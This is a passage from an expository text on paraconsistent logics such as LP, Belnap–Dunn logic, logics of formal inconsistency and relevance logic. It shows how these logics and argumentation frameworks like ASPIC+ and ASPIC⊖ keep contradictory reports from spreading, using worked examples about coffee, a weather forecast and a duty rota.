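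To see the effect, return to the coffee, with p for John's statement that it contains sugar, ¬p for Mary's denial and r for the forecast of rain. A third person now adds that either the coffee contains no sugar or it is sweet (¬p ∨ q). The set is {p, ¬p, ¬p ∨ q, r}. Classically, it entails everything. In LP, let p be B, q be F and r be T:

- p is B, so it holds.
- ¬p is also B, so it holds.
- ¬p ∨ q is B, because ¬p is B and q is F.
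- r is T.

All four premises hold under this assignment and q does not, so q does not follow from them. The claim ¬r is F under the same assignment, so it does not follow either. The claim r still follows because it is a premise. The disagreement about sugar can therefore no longer be used to deduce that the forecast is wrong.

LP has the same logical truths as classical logic and differs only in which inferences from premises it allows. Even ¬(p ∧ ¬p), the law of non-contradiction, holds under every assignment, though when p is B, both the law and the contradiction it negates are B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that B can represent a commitment, such as accepting reports on both sides, and need not mean that a sentence really is both true and false.

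### Belnap–Dunn logic: what the computer was told

LP has no value for a claim on which there is no information. Belnap needed one for his computer, so he used a four-valued logic that J. Michael Dunn had already studied. In this logic, as Antunes and Rodrigues explain, true means "told true" only, false means "told false" only, both means that the reports conflict, and neither means that there are no reports.

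The computer can work out separately whether a compound claim counts as told true and whether it counts as told false. It counts p ∧ q as told true if it was told that p is true and told that q is true, and as told false if it was told that p is false or told that q is false. It counts p ∨ q as told true if it was told that p is true or told that q is true, and as told false if it was told that p is false and told that q is false. It counts ¬p as told true if it was told that p is false, and as told false if it was told that p is true.

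These rules sometimes give surprising results. Suppose the computer has conflicting reports about p and none about q. It was told that p is false, so it counts p ∧ q as told false. It was not told that q is true, so it does not count p ∧ q as told true. The conjunction is therefore simply false, although neither p nor q is. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which uses this logic to model conflicts, describes this as a pessimistic way of combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

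*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* objects that Belnap's approach confuses truth values with states of information. For example, let p be "the coffee contains sugar". If the computer has no report about sugar, excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p, has the value "neither". But anyone who thinks that the coffee either contains sugar or does not can accept p ∨ ¬p without any reports. The objection is serious if the four values are meant to describe the coffee. It is weaker if they summarise the reports, but then "false" in the output is not a finding about the world.

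The values have two orderings. The truth order runs from false to true, with both and neither in between. The information order starts at neither, rises to true and false, and ends at both. *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) credits Belnap as the first to identify these two orderings. The information order makes the earlier point about deletion precise. A new report can only move a claim up this order, for example from neither to true and then to both, while deleting two conflicting reports moves it back to neither.

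*On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (Martins, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) obtains LP from the four-valued Belnap–Dunn logic by leaving out the value *neither*. Every LP assignment is therefore also a Belnap–Dunn assignment, so the assignment from the coffee example shows that neither q nor ¬r follows in Belnap–Dunn logic either. The premise r is still kept.

### Marking a claim as consistent

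Logics of formal inconsistency, or LFIs, grew out of work by the Brazilian logician Newton da Costa. They add an operator ∘ to the language, where ∘p means that p is consistent. Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, define the family by three conditions:

1. A claim and its negation do not always entail everything.
2. A claim, its negation and the statement that the claim is consistent do entail everything.
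3. For some claim, the consistency statement does not entail everything when combined with only the claim or only its negation.

The second condition is the principle of gentle explosion. The third ensures that the consistency statement is not itself absurd.

Jain and Basu use an LFI called mbCiw, which has only the values 1 and 0. "And" and "or" work classically. If p is 0, then ¬p is 1, but if p is 1, ¬p can be 1 or 0. ∘p is 1 unless p and ¬p are both 1.

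For the coffee set, let p, ¬p and r be 1, and let q and ¬r be 0. The premise ¬p ∨ q is 1 because ¬p is. As in LP, r follows but q and ¬r do not. If we add ∘p, which rules out p and ¬p both being 1, no valuation satisfies the premises, so everything follows, including q and ¬r.

The mark is more useful if Mary withdraws her statement. The premises are then {p, ¬p ∨ q, r}, and q still does not follow from them, because a valuation may make both p and ¬p equal to 1 even though nobody asserts ¬p. Adding ∘p excludes such valuations. Since ¬p must then be 0, ¬p ∨ q can be 1 only if q is 1, so the coffee is sweet.

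Marking one claim does not affect the others. Suppose Mary has not withdrawn her statement and the file also contains ¬r ∨ s, where s stands for "the match is off". If r carries the mark and p does not, s follows from r and ¬r ∨ s, while the dispute about sugar remains harmless. In related logics, Martins and colleagues take the operator to mean that a user with the right privileges has certified the information as reliable. A designer of an argument system might certify its axioms in this way but not its presumptions.

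Another, less obvious weakness of LFIs is that in the basic system, mbC, two equivalent claims can have negations that are not equivalent. For example, p and p ∧ p always have the same value, but ¬p can be 1 while ¬(p ∧ p) is 0. Mary's denial might therefore contradict John's statement in one form and not in another, which is awkward for a system that identifies attacks by looking for negations. Coniglio and Mallea (2026), in *Self-extensional logics of formal inconsistency*, study a stronger system in which equivalent claims can replace each other everywhere. They examine every pair of fourteen natural axioms that could be added to it and find six minimal pairs that turn it into classical logic. The three-valued LFI1, which Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch describe as LP with an added inconsistency operator, avoids the problem with p ∧ p because the value of a claim determines the value of its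 negation.

### Requiring a connection

Relevance logics reject explosion for a different reason, which is that a dispute over sugar has nothing to do with the weather. Alan Ross Anderson and Belnap developed them to require that premises bear on their conclusion. According to Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators*, supporters of these logics at first treated relevance and the preservation of truth as separate merits. Some later argued that irrelevant inferences can lead from truth to error, so that preserving truth requires relevance.

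The usual formal test of relevance is variable sharing, which requires A and B to have at least one atom in common whenever A → B is a logical truth of a relevance logic. This excludes (p ∧ ¬p) → r, so explosion fails. Sharing an atom is not sufficient, because (p ∧ ¬p) → (p ∧ r) passes the test but would still allow r to be derived from the contradiction. Relevance logics must therefore reject that formula too.

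LP does not meet this standard, because it allows the inference from p to r ∨ ¬r, whose conclusion is a logical truth. Belnap–Dunn logic blocks this inference because r can be neither true nor false. Belnap–Dunn logic is a fragment of the standard relevance logics, which add a conditional.

Richard and Val Routley gave a semantics in which each possible world w has a partner w*, and ¬p is true at w if p is false at w*. Suppose p is true at w and false at w*. Then p and ¬p are both true at w, and so is ¬p ∨ q. If r is also true at w, all four coffee premises are true there, even if q is false. As in LP, r follows from the premises but q does not.

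The result changes if we replace the third premise with the relevant conditional p → q, "if the coffee contains sugar, it is sweet". In relevance logics, q follows from p and p → q by modus ponens, even when the premises also include ¬p. John's disputed statement and the conditional therefore imply that the coffee is sweet. An argument system need not accept this conclusion, because Mary's argument can still attack the one that contains John's statement.

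The relevant conditional also contraposes, so p → q entails ¬q → ¬p. Dung and Thang prove that a monotonic logic closed under contraposition is explosive, but their proof relies on adding an unused premise s to q. Relevance logics do not allow the corresponding step from q to s → q, because s contributes nothing to deriving q. They can therefore keep contraposition for conditionals without letting a contradiction refute an unrelated claim.

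### The cost of losing disjunctive syllogism

The main drawback of LP is that disjunctive syllogism fails even when the premises are consistent. For example, the set {p, ¬p ∨ q} contains no statement from Mary and is consistent, but if p is B and q is F, both premises hold and q does not. Material implication, which defines "if p then q" as ¬p ∨ q, therefore does not support modus ponens in LP. Jaśkowski had required a paraconsistent logic to be rich enough for practical inference, and LP does poorly on this requirement.

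Disjunctive syllogism fails in LP because a disjunction may hold through only one of its parts. If the sole basis for ¬p ∨ q is Mary's statement that ¬p, then q gets no support from John's statement that p, and combining the two statements to derive q merely repeats the two-step derivation of explosion. Disjunctive syllogism is safe when something other than ¬p supports the disjunction, or when p and ¬p cannot hold together. LP cannot express the second condition. If every atom except q has the value B, every formula built from those atoms also has the value B and so holds. No extra premise that leaves q out can therefore restore the inference from p and ¬p ∨ q to q.

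One reply is that classical logic remains correct in consistent domains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares classical logic to Newtonian physics, which still works for medium-sized objects, and says that nothing is wrong with classical reasoning for sudoku puzzles, taxes or murder mysteries. This is reasonable advice for a person who knows that the domain is consistent, but it is little help to Belnap's computer, because its data may contain contradictions that nobody can be sure of finding.

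The structure of argument systems partly offsets this drawback. ASPIC+ represents a rule such as "a married man has a wife" as a rule of inference, which the program can apply regardless of how the base logic defines "or". Relevance logics and LFIs also have conditionals that support modus ponens. But a designer still loses an ordinary form of reasoning, which is to eliminate options from a list of alternatives, as in the case of Ann and Ben.

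#### Restoring it with consistency marks

An LFI restores disjunctive syllogism for marked claims. In mbC, the derivation uses an axiom for the operator and the ordinary rule of reasoning by cases:

1. ∘p, p and ¬p ∨ q (premises)
2. ¬p → q (from ∘p and p, by gentle explosion)
3. q → q (a logical truth)
4. q (from lines 1, 2 and 3, by cases)

This restores the classical inference exactly where someone vouches for the claim. But someone has to supply the marks, and they can be wrong. If an official certifies John's statement and Mary's denial is also in the file, the result is full explosion, which again puts the forecast at risk. Certification is therefore safest when few claims need it. Marking every claim that has no known denial would bring back the danger of hidden contradictions.

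#### Restoring it by default

Another reply, which needs no marks, is to treat consistency as a default assumption, as Priest (1991) does in *Minimally inconsistent LP*. A reasoner considers only the least contradictory of the LP assignments that make the premises hold. For propositional examples like these, the reasoner discards an assignment if another one also makes the premises hold and gives the value B to a proper subset of the same atoms.

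Now q follows from {p, ¬p ∨ q}, because the premises can hold without any atom being B, and every such assignment makes q true. Once Mary adds ¬p, p has to be B and q may be either true or false, so the conclusion that the coffee is sweet no longer follows. Reasoning from the forecast still works normally. We can infer s from r and ¬r ∨ s because nothing requires r to be B.

| Logic | Does q follow from {p, ¬p ∨ q, r}? | Does q follow once we add ¬p? | Does ¬r follow once we add ¬p? |
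|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LP | No | No | No |
| Belnap–Dunn logic | No | No | No |
| mbCiw, no marks | No | No | No |
| mbCiw, p marked consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | Yes | No | No |

Priest shows that this logic agrees with classical logic in consistent situations and that it makes a theory trivial only if LP already does. The first result answers much of Caminada and colleagues' worry about backward compatibility, since consistent premises keep all their classical consequences.

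Diderik Batens and other logicians in Belgium developed a related approach, adaptive logic, which allows disjunctive syllogism unless a contradiction blocks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five premises, here relettered: a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬b ∨ c, ¬c and c ∨ d. From ¬c and c ∨ d we may infer d, provided that c is not contradictory. But a and ¬a ∨ b give b, which with ¬b ∨ c gives c. Since c contradicts ¬c, we have to withdraw d, even though we have added no premise. Minimally inconsistent LP does not yield d either. Its least contradictory assignments make just one of a, b and c contradictory, and when that one is c, d may be false. Treating claims as consistent by default thus restores classical inferences only where the premises give no reason to suspect that the claims involved are contradictory.

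Priest makes the larger claim that minimally inconsistent LP is a universal logic, suitable for reasoning about any subject. Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, argues that either the logic is plainly unsuitable for that role or its role is a mystery. Golan (2023), in *A Simple Sequent System for Minimally Inconsistent Lp*, provides a proof system for the logic and uses it to answer Beall. An argument system can use the default without settling this dispute, because it needs a good way to reason from conflicting claims, not a single logic for every purpose.

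It cannot use minimally inconsistent LP as its base logic, though, at least under Arieli and colleagues' definition, which requires a base logic to be monotonic. In minimally inconsistent LP, Mary's ¬p cancels a conclusion that followed before she spoke. If q followed from p and ¬p ∨ q by a strict rule, it would still follow after she said ¬p. The presumption that a claim is consistent therefore has to enter as something that other arguments can defeat, or through the choice of which arguments to accept.

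## Argument systems built on such logics

A paraconsistent base logic can stop a dispute about sugar from refuting a weather forecast. But the logic is monotonic, so John's statement remains a conclusion even after Mary denies it. Arieli (2023), in *Argumentation-based Approaches to Paraconsistency*, gives this as a reason to combine paraconsistent logic with argumentation. The logic keeps the contradiction from spreading, and the attacks between arguments determine which conclusions to withdraw.

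### Arguments over four truth values

Umeda, Takahashi and Sawamura (2004), at Niigata University in Japan, built an early system of this kind. *An Argumentation Framework based on Paraconsistent Logic* describes how it used a four-valued logic so that people could argue from inconsistent knowledge bases. The same group also worked with annotated logic programs, in which every basic claim has a truth value, and developed a general version in *Formal Argumentation Frameworks for the Extended Generalized Annotated Logic Programs*.

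In an annotated program, John's and Mary's statements could appear as *sugar: true* and *sugar: false*. A rule could take a third entry, *sugar: both*, as a condition and conclude that somebody should taste the coffee. An argument is a chain of such rules, so it can start or end with a contradiction without implying every other claim.

Using Belnap's logic calls for a new definition of attack. Negation in this logic exchanges "told true" and "told false", so if a claim has the value *both*, its negation does too. Someone who gives the value *both* to "the coffee contains sugar" therefore agrees completely with someone who gives it to "the coffee contains no sugar", although one sentence negates the other. For this reason, the Niigata group defined attacks by differences between the values that arguments assign. Under this definition, a person who thinks that the reports of sugar are simply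 true can still disagree with one who thinks that the evidence conflicts. Preferences based on social norms help to decide between competing arguments.

Umeda and colleagues specify the accepted arguments in two ways. One is a fixpoint semantics, which, like the construction of Dung's grounded extension, applies a test of acceptability repeatedly until the set of arguments stops changing. The other is a dialectical proof theory, in which a proponent puts forward an argument and has to answer an opponent's attacks. The paper proves this theory sound and complete, meaning that the proponent can defend an argument in such a dialogue if and only if it is acceptable under the fixpoint semantics. These proofs do not show that the conclusions of the accepted arguments are consistent or closed under strict rules, tests that Caminada and Amgoud proposed only three years later.

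Sawamura and Takahashi, in *Applying Logic of Multiple-Valued Argumentation*, let the method's values form any complete lattice, which is an ordering in which every set of values has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The values could be degrees of certainty from 0 to 1, for example. Sawamura and Takahashi treat the four values as a special case suited to the tetralemma, a scheme from Eastern philosophy in which a claim may be true, false, both or neither.

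### Arguments as sequents

In the Niigata systems, claims include truth values, so the systems' definitions apply only to annotated programs. Ofer Arieli's *A Sequent-Based Representation of Logical Argumentation* (2013) proposed a format that works for many logics, and *Sequent-based logical argumentation* (Arieli and Straßer, 2015) extended it. Both papers use sequents, a notation Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1934 to study proofs. The sequent Γ ⇒ ψ has a finite set of premises Γ on the left and a conclusion ψ on the right. Unlike in ASPIC+, the arrow does not mark a defeasible rule.

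A sequent calculus is a set of rules for deriving sequents from simpler ones. An argument from a set of claims S is any derivable sequent Γ ⇒ ψ whose premises Γ all belong to S. The base logic can be any logic with a sound and complete sequent calculus, meaning one that derives Γ ⇒ ψ exactly when ψ follows from Γ in that logic. Later work such as *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (2018) also leaves the choice of base logic open.

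Arieli and Straßer drop the usual requirements that an argument's premises be consistent and include nothing unnecessary. In LP and in Belnap's logic, every set of formulas built from "not", "and" and "or" is satisfiable, so requiring satisfiable premises would exclude nothing. The ban on unnecessary premises excludes the argument p, q ⇒ p ∨ q, although two pieces of evidence for a conclusion may be better than one. It can also rule out the result of joining two acceptable arguments. The arguments p, ¬p ∨ q ⇒ q and q, ¬q ∨ p ⇒ p are both allowed, but combining them gives an argument for p from p and two unnecessary premises, which is not. Finally, deciding whether a minimal set of premises for a conclusion exists is, in general, harder than the problems in NP, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false.

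### Attacks on sequents

Attacks are elimination rules, which remove a sequent when a suitable counterargument is available. Let Γ₁ ⇒ ψ₁ be the attacker and Γ₂ ⇒ ψ₂ its target, and let ⋀Γ be the conjunction of the formulas in Γ.

| Rule | Condition for the attack |
|---|---|
| Defeat | ψ₁ entails ¬⋀Γ₂ |
| Direct defeat | ψ₁ entails ¬γ for a single premise γ in Γ₂ |
| Undercut | ψ₁ is equivalent to ¬⋀Γ′ for some part Γ′ of Γ₂ |
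| Direct undercut | ψ₁ is equivalent to ¬γ for a single premise γ in Γ₂ |
| Rebuttal | ψ₁ is equivalent to ¬ψ₂ |

Only rebuttal targets the conclusion. "Undercut" means something different here than in ASPIC+, where Olga's undercutting attack denied that a defeasible rule applied. Sequent-based arguments of this basic kind contain no defeasible rules, so an undercut denies one or more premises.

Some of these rules differ less than they appear to. If ψ₁ entails ¬γ, then the premises that yield ψ₁ also yield ¬γ. Direct undercut can therefore remove any target that direct defeat can, using an attacker with the same premises.

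In this system, the base logic determines both which sequents are arguments and which attacks exist, because "entails" and "equivalent" in the table mean entailment and equivalence in that logic. The arguments and attacks form a Dung graph, and Dung's semantics determine its extensions as usual.

### The rota in LP

Consider the rota again, with the entries p (Ann is on the night shift), q (Ben is on the night shift) and ¬(p ∧ q) (they are not both on it). Let direct undercut be the only attack rule. In classical logic, any two entries yield an argument against the third:

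- p, q ⇒ p ∧ q
- p, ¬(p ∧ q) ⇒ ¬q
- q, ¬(p ∧ q) ⇒ ¬p

As before, the grounded extension contains none of the entries, and each of the three preferred extensions gives up one of them.

LP allows the argument for p ∧ q but not the arguments for ¬q and ¬p. Let p be B (both) and q be T. Then p ∧ q is B, so ¬(p ∧ q) is B too. All three entries hold but ¬q is F, so ¬q does not follow from them. Exchanging the values of p and q shows the same for ¬p. So nothing attacks the entries p and q, or the argument from them to p ∧ q. That argument attacks every argument that has ¬(p ∧ q) as a premise. All of Dung's semantics now give the same single extension, in which Ann and Ben are both on the night shift and the entry that rules this out is rejected.

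Arieli and Straßer give this example to show that the base logic can change the conclusions. LP lacks disjunctive syllogism, so it cannot derive ¬q from p and ¬(p ∧ q), but it can still derive p ∧ q from p and q by the rule for "and". The entries about Ann and Ben are therefore accepted because LP provides no way to attack them. This is hard to defend as a judgement about the rota, since no one has reason to trust those entries more.

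The outcome also depends on the attack rule. With undercut instead of direct undercut, the entry ¬(p ∧ q) attacks the argument for p ∧ q in return, because it negates the conjunction of that argument's two premises. The grounded extension then contains p and q, but neither p ∧ q nor its negation.

Attacks can only remove conclusions. Arieli and Straßer prove that every accepted conclusion follows from the premises in the base logic, and that if no argument attacks another, the accepted conclusions are exactly the ones that follow. A system built on a paraconsistent logic is therefore paraconsistent too, but it also can't draw any inference that the logic doesn't support. With LP as the base logic, for example, no argument leads from "Ann or Ben is on duty" and "Ann is not on duty" to the conclusion that Ben is, and no choice of extensions can add that conclusion.

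### Relevance in the attack rules

Arieli and Straßer also offer a way to limit the effects of contradictions without weakening the logic. In classical logic with the premises {p, ¬p, r}, the sequent p, ¬p ⇒ ¬r is an argument that undercuts r ⇒ r. Their relevant attack rules require the attacker's premises to share an atom with the target's premises. The attack fails because p, which is about sugar, and r, the forecast, are different atoms.

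Adding r as an unneeded premise could get around this, giving the attacker p, ¬p, r ⇒ ¬r. A second condition rules out such attackers by requiring that no other set of premises yield the same conclusion using only some of the same atoms. Here {p, ¬p} already yields ¬r without the atom r.

The drawback is that the attacks depend on how people write their claims. Suppose a set of claims contains p, p → r, p ∧ q ∧ r and ¬r. The argument from p and p → r to r attacks ¬r, but the one from p ∧ q ∧ r does not, because it includes the extra atom q. If someone splits the conjunction into p, q and r, the new set is classically equivalent to the old one, but now the bare assertion of r attacks ¬r and the argument from p and p → r no longer does.

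The ordinary rules can also protect unrelated conclusions. Arieli and Straßer prove that a conclusion supported by every extension survives the addition of unrelated information if the system has a rule, such as undercut, that can target several premises at once, and if the base logic meets three conditions:

- Consistent information about another subject never helps to derive a conclusion.
- If a finite set Γ entails everything, then ¬⋀Γ is a logical truth.
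- Whatever entails ¬⋀Γ also entails ¬⋀Γ′ for every finite Γ′ that contains Γ.

Both classical logic and LP meet these conditions.

### The pre-relevance theorem

Survival under added information is half of non-interference. The other half is that the added information yields no new conclusions about the original subject. Borg and Straßer derive both halves from pre-relevance when each attack targets a single premise. The exact condition is as follows:

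A logic satisfies *Pre-Relevance* if any φ that follows from S₁ ∪ S₂ also follows from some subset of S₁, provided that S₂ shares no atoms with S₁ or φ.

To see how this gives non-interference, let S₁ be a set of claims about the weather and S₂ a set of claims about the coffee.

1. Suppose an argument with premises from both stocks attacks an argument about the weather. Its conclusion negates a weather premise, so it contains only weather atoms. By Pre-Relevance, the same conclusion follows from weather premises alone, and we can trim the attacker accordingly.
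2. Anything that attacks the trimmed argument also attacks the original, which has all the same premises and possibly more. A defence using only weather claims is therefore enough.
3. It follows that the weather arguments in any extension of the merged stock form an extension of the weather stock. Conversely, every extension of the weather stock is part of some extension of the merged one.
4. If an accepted argument for a weather claim uses coffee premises, we can trim it too. The shorter argument is open to no new attacks, so the same extension accepts it.

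Merging the two stocks therefore does not change the conclusions about the weather. The third step can fail under stable semantics, because the coffee stock may have no stable extension to combine with the weather stock's.

Borg and Straßer name several sources of arguments that satisfy the condition.

| Source of arguments | Pre-relevant? |
|---|---|
| The semi-relevance logic RM, and other relevance logics | Yes |
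| Classical logic with consistent premises only | Yes |
| What follows classically from all, or from some, of the maximal consistent subsets of the premises | Yes |
| A list of rules about a particular subject, with the rules themselves counted as premises | Yes |
| Unrestricted classical logic | No |

LP also qualifies. If φ does not follow from S₁, some assignment makes S₁ hold and φ false. Giving every atom of S₂ the value B makes all of S₂ hold too and leaves φ false, so φ does not follow from the merged set. The same argument works for Belnap–Dunn logic, but not for a logic of formal inconsistency if people may add consistency marks, because p, ¬p and ∘p together entail claims about any subject.

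Pre-Relevance does not require a non-classical logic, because classical logic satisfies it whenever the premises are consistent. If S₁ ∪ S₂ is consistent and φ does not follow from S₁, we can combine a classical assignment that makes S₁ true and φ false with another that makes S₂ true. The two assignments concern different atoms, so they cannot conflict. A designer can therefore keep every classical inference from consistent premises and count nothing else as an argument.

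This refusal must apply to whole arguments to block the detour through "or". That is easy to ensure in Borg and Straßer's system because each argument lists all the premises from which its conclusion follows. A system that chains together steps of reasoning from some maximal consistent subset allows the detour.

Their result extends to ASPIC systems without preferences. They translate each ASPIC argument into a set of premises and a conclusion, counting its defeasible rules and those rules' conclusions as premises that other arguments can attack. If the strict rules come from a pre-relevant logic and a claim's contraries contain no new atoms, non-interference holds under grounded, complete and preferred semantics. This protects the forecast even when John and Mary both call themselves unreliable. The result does not guarantee the other postulates, and Grooters and Prakken found that ASPIC+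 with LP can violate indirect consistency.

Borg and Straßer also study cumulativity, which means that adding an accepted conclusion to the stock does not change what else the system accepts. RM guarantees this under grounded semantics when attacks target single premises, because it satisfies Cut, which means that nothing new follows when a conclusion is added to the set that yields it. Reasoning from some maximal consistent subset does not satisfy Cut. Grooters and Prakken show this with a stock like the one about the weather, containing x ("it is sunny") and ¬x ∧ y ("it is not sunny and the temperature is 18 degrees"). The second entry yields y. If we add y as a separate claim, x and y form a consistent set that yields x ∧ y, which did not follow before.

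### Are relevance logics monotonic?

RM appears in Borg and Straßer's list, but Grooters and Prakken exclude all relevance logics from their study. They say that ASPIC+ needs a monotonic logic for its strict rules and, citing a 1988 book by Stephen Read, that relevance logics are nonmonotonic. The two papers seem to disagree because they use different notions of consequence.

On one notion of consequence, a conclusion follows from some premises only if the reasoner uses all of them. The relevant conditional expresses this requirement, so if r follows from p and q in this sense, p → (q → r) is a logical truth. According to *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011), relevance logics characteristically lack the theorem A → (B → A). So p follows from p, but not from p and q together, because the reasoner doesn't use q. Adding q removes a consequence, and in this sense Grooters and Prakken are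 right that relevance logics are nonmonotonic.

The other notion is derivability. *Relation algebras of Sugihara, Belnap, Meyer, and Church* (2019) presents RM with fourteen axioms and two rules: modus ponens, which takes us from A and A → B to B, and adjunction, which takes us from A and B to A ∧ B. A conclusion is derivable from a set of premises if these rules let us reach it in finitely many steps from members of the set and theorems of RM. A derivation need not use every premise, so anything derivable from a set is also derivable from any larger set. Derivability is therefore monotonic, and it gives RM the ordinary kind of consequence relation that Borg and Straßer use. It does not bring back explosion, since p and ¬p still do not yield an unrelated r.

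RM is a compromise between relevance and classical logic. It adds the "mingle" axiom, A → (A → A), to the standard relevance logic R. One of its theorems is (A → B) ∨ (B → A), so in RM at least one of any two claims implies the other, however unrelated they are. But Borg and Straßer's theorem does not depend on RM, since they say that other relevance logics also satisfy Pre-Relevance.

Even the stricter notion of consequence may do no harm in an argument system. Grooters and Prakken want strict rules to be monotonic because ASPIC+ does not allow attacks on conclusions that follow strictly. If new information could cancel a strict conclusion, the system would have no way to represent this. In a relevance logic, however, the added premise is merely unused, which gives no reason to doubt the conclusion. The system can still build the argument from p to p after q is added, because an argument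 need not use every available claim as a premise.

In minimally inconsistent LP, however, the added premise does give a reason to withdraw the conclusion. Assumption-based argumentation can handle this case by treating "this claim is not contradictory" as an assumption that other arguments may attack.

Grooters and Prakken's reason for excluding relevance logics therefore does not rule out basing strict rules on derivability in RM or another relevance logic. They tested other paraconsistent logics instead, so their results do not show whether such rules would keep the accepted conclusions of ASPIC+ consistent.

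## The case for keeping classical logic and changing the argument system

A designer who uses LP or a relevance logic gives up classical inferences everywhere to stop a few arguments that nobody would accept. In the coffee example, John's argument J for sugar (q) and Mary's argument M against it (¬q) combine by explosion into C, an argument that it will not rain (¬s). C contains J and M, which attack each other, so no extension contains C under any of Dung's semantics. C does harm only because an argument can block others without being acceptable itself. A defender of classical logic can therefore say that the inference from q and ¬q to ¬s is harmless until someone uses it to attack the forecast, and that the remedy is to restrict the arguments rather than change the logic.

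A system that succeeds in this keeps every classical inference, including the step from "Ann or Ben is on duty" and "Ann is not" to "Ben is". There is also a principled reason to want such steps. Prakken, in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, explains that anyone who accepts the antecedents of a strict rule must accept its conclusion "no matter what", and that ideally the semantics of the language determines which rules are strict. If "or" and "not" have their classical truth tables, a reasoner who accepts the two claims about the rota cannot rationally refuse the conclusion about Ben. An advocate of LP would reply that those truth tables are in dispute. But many designers who want to tolerate contradictory reports accept the classical meaning of "or" and would rather not change it just to keep the contradictions from affecting an unrelated weather forecast.

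### Removing inconsistent arguments

The most direct way to control the arguments is to delete those that contradict themselves. Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski did this in ASPIC Lite, a system in the ASPIC family that takes its strict rules from classical logic. The system keeps an argument only if its conclusion and those of all its subarguments are jointly consistent.

Modgil and Prakken also developed a version of ASPIC+ in which every argument must have consistent premises, and they proved closure and consistency for it. This requirement would not stop C from attacking the forecast. The premises of C are records that John said one thing and Mary another, and these records are consistent, since people often disagree. The contradiction appears only after the defeasible steps from what each person said to what is true.

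C fails the test in ASPIC Lite because q and ¬q are both conclusions of its subarguments. C′, which takes the detour through q ∨ ¬s, also fails because it still contains J and M. The weak consequence relation does allow the detour, since it only requires each separate step to have consistent premises. With both arguments excluded, nothing attacks the forecaster's argument F, and even the grounded extension contains it.

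The forecast also survives when John and Mary each say, "I am unreliable," because once the system has deleted C, the forecast no longer needs J or M to defend it. The argument from John's remark undercuts itself, but the system keeps it because its conclusions are consistent, so there is still no stable extension.

According to Cramer and Friese, ASPIC Lite satisfies closure, consistency, non-interference and crash-resistance. Closure is the least obvious of these, because a system that deletes arguments might accept several claims but have no argument left for another claim that they strictly imply. ASPIC Lite avoids this problem as long as every attack succeeds. However, Wu and Podlaszewski found that closure can fail once the system has preferences and ranks arguments by the last-link principle, under which an argument's strength depends on the last defeasible rules it uses.

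A variation on the coffee example shows how closure can fail. Let t stand for "the coffee is sweet". John is a poor witness, so the rule for inferring that his statement is true is weak. The rule that sugared coffee is sweet is strong. Mary is a good witness, so the rule for inferring that her statement is true is also strong, but this time she says only that the coffee is not both sugared and sweet.

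- J: John says q ⇒ q (weak)
- T: J ⇒ t (strong)
- N: Mary says ¬(q ∧ t) ⇒ ¬(q ∧ t) (strong)

The three conclusions cannot all be true, and classical logic provides an argument against each of them:

- J, N → ¬t attacks T. One of its last defeasible rules is John's weak one, so it is weaker than T and the attack fails.
- J, T → q ∧ t attacks N and fails for the same reason.
- T, N → ¬q attacks J. Its last defeasible rules are both strong, so the attack would succeed. But T contains J, so the conclusions of this argument's subarguments include q as well as ¬q, and the system has deleted it.

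Nothing defeats J, T or N, so the system accepts all three. It also accepts both q ∧ t and its negation, which violates direct consistency. Strict closure fails too, because these claims classically entail every formula, including ¬s, and the system has deleted the arguments for most of them. Without preferences, the argument J, N → ¬t would have defeated T, and no extension could have contained J, T and N together.

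Standard ASPIC+ avoids this result because it keeps the argument for ¬q, which defeats J. Since that argument depends on J, it also defeats itself and cannot belong to any extension. Any other argument that defeats it must likewise attack J while depending on J. Therefore no extension can defend J, and none can contain J or T. The case for deletion was that C blocks other arguments although no extension can contain it, but here only an argument of the same kind prevents the system from accepting a contradiction.

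### Attacking several conclusions at once

A system can instead keep its inconsistent arguments and ensure that something defeats them. This is difficult in ASPIC+ because a rebuttal must contradict the conclusion of a single defeasible rule. Cramer and Friese note that this restriction can also give counter-intuitive results in a dialogue. In the example about John's marriage, an opponent with evidence that he has no wife cannot directly attack the conclusion that he has one, and must first argue that he is not married.

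ASPIC−, a variant of ASPIC+, drops the restriction and allows attacks on any conclusion that depends on a defeasible rule. This makes the dialogue about John's marriage more natural, but the forecast is still not accepted. F can now attack C in return, because C depends on the two witnesses' presumptions. But F and C then attack each other, so grounded semantics still accepts neither.

Jesse Heyninck and Christian Straßer went further in *Revisiting Unrestricted Rebut and Preferences in Structured Argumentation* (2017) with ASPIC⊖, a system in which one attack can target several conclusions at once. An argument *a* generally rebuts (or "gen-rebuts") an argument *b* if *b* uses at least one defeasible rule and *a*'s conclusion is ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ), where each φᵢ is the conclusion of some subargument of *b*. The attack doesn't require determining which of these conclusions is false.

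This makes it possible to use a logical truth against C:

- D: → ¬(q ∧ ¬q)

D cannot attack C in ASPIC+, but in ASPIC⊖ it can, because it contradicts the two witnesses' conclusions taken together. It therefore defeats C, C′ and every other argument that contains both J and M. Nothing can attack D, because it uses no defeasible rules. The grounded extension contains D, which defends F, so the system accepts the forecast and leaves the dispute about sugar open. Explosion is still a valid inference, and C is still an argument.

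The same kind of attack solves the case of John the poor witness. ASPIC⊖ ranks arguments by their weakest defeasible rule, so T, which contains J, now counts as weak. N successfully attacks T by denying q and t jointly. N also defeats the argument for ¬q, since that argument contains T. The grounded extension therefore contains J and N, along with ¬t, which follows from them. The conclusion that the coffee contains sugar but is not sweet fits what both witnesses said.

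Heyninck and Straßer showed that ASPIC⊖ satisfies closure, consistency and non-interference under grounded semantics. Their result requires a total order of the defeasible rules, so any two rules must be comparable in strength. In *A Fully Rational Argumentation System for Preordered Defeasible Rules* (2019), they criticise this requirement because agents may not know how two rules compare, and different agents may rank them differently. They show that several postulates can fail if the system allows incomparable rules, and how to avoid these failures for many ways of deriving the strength of arguments from the strength of rules.

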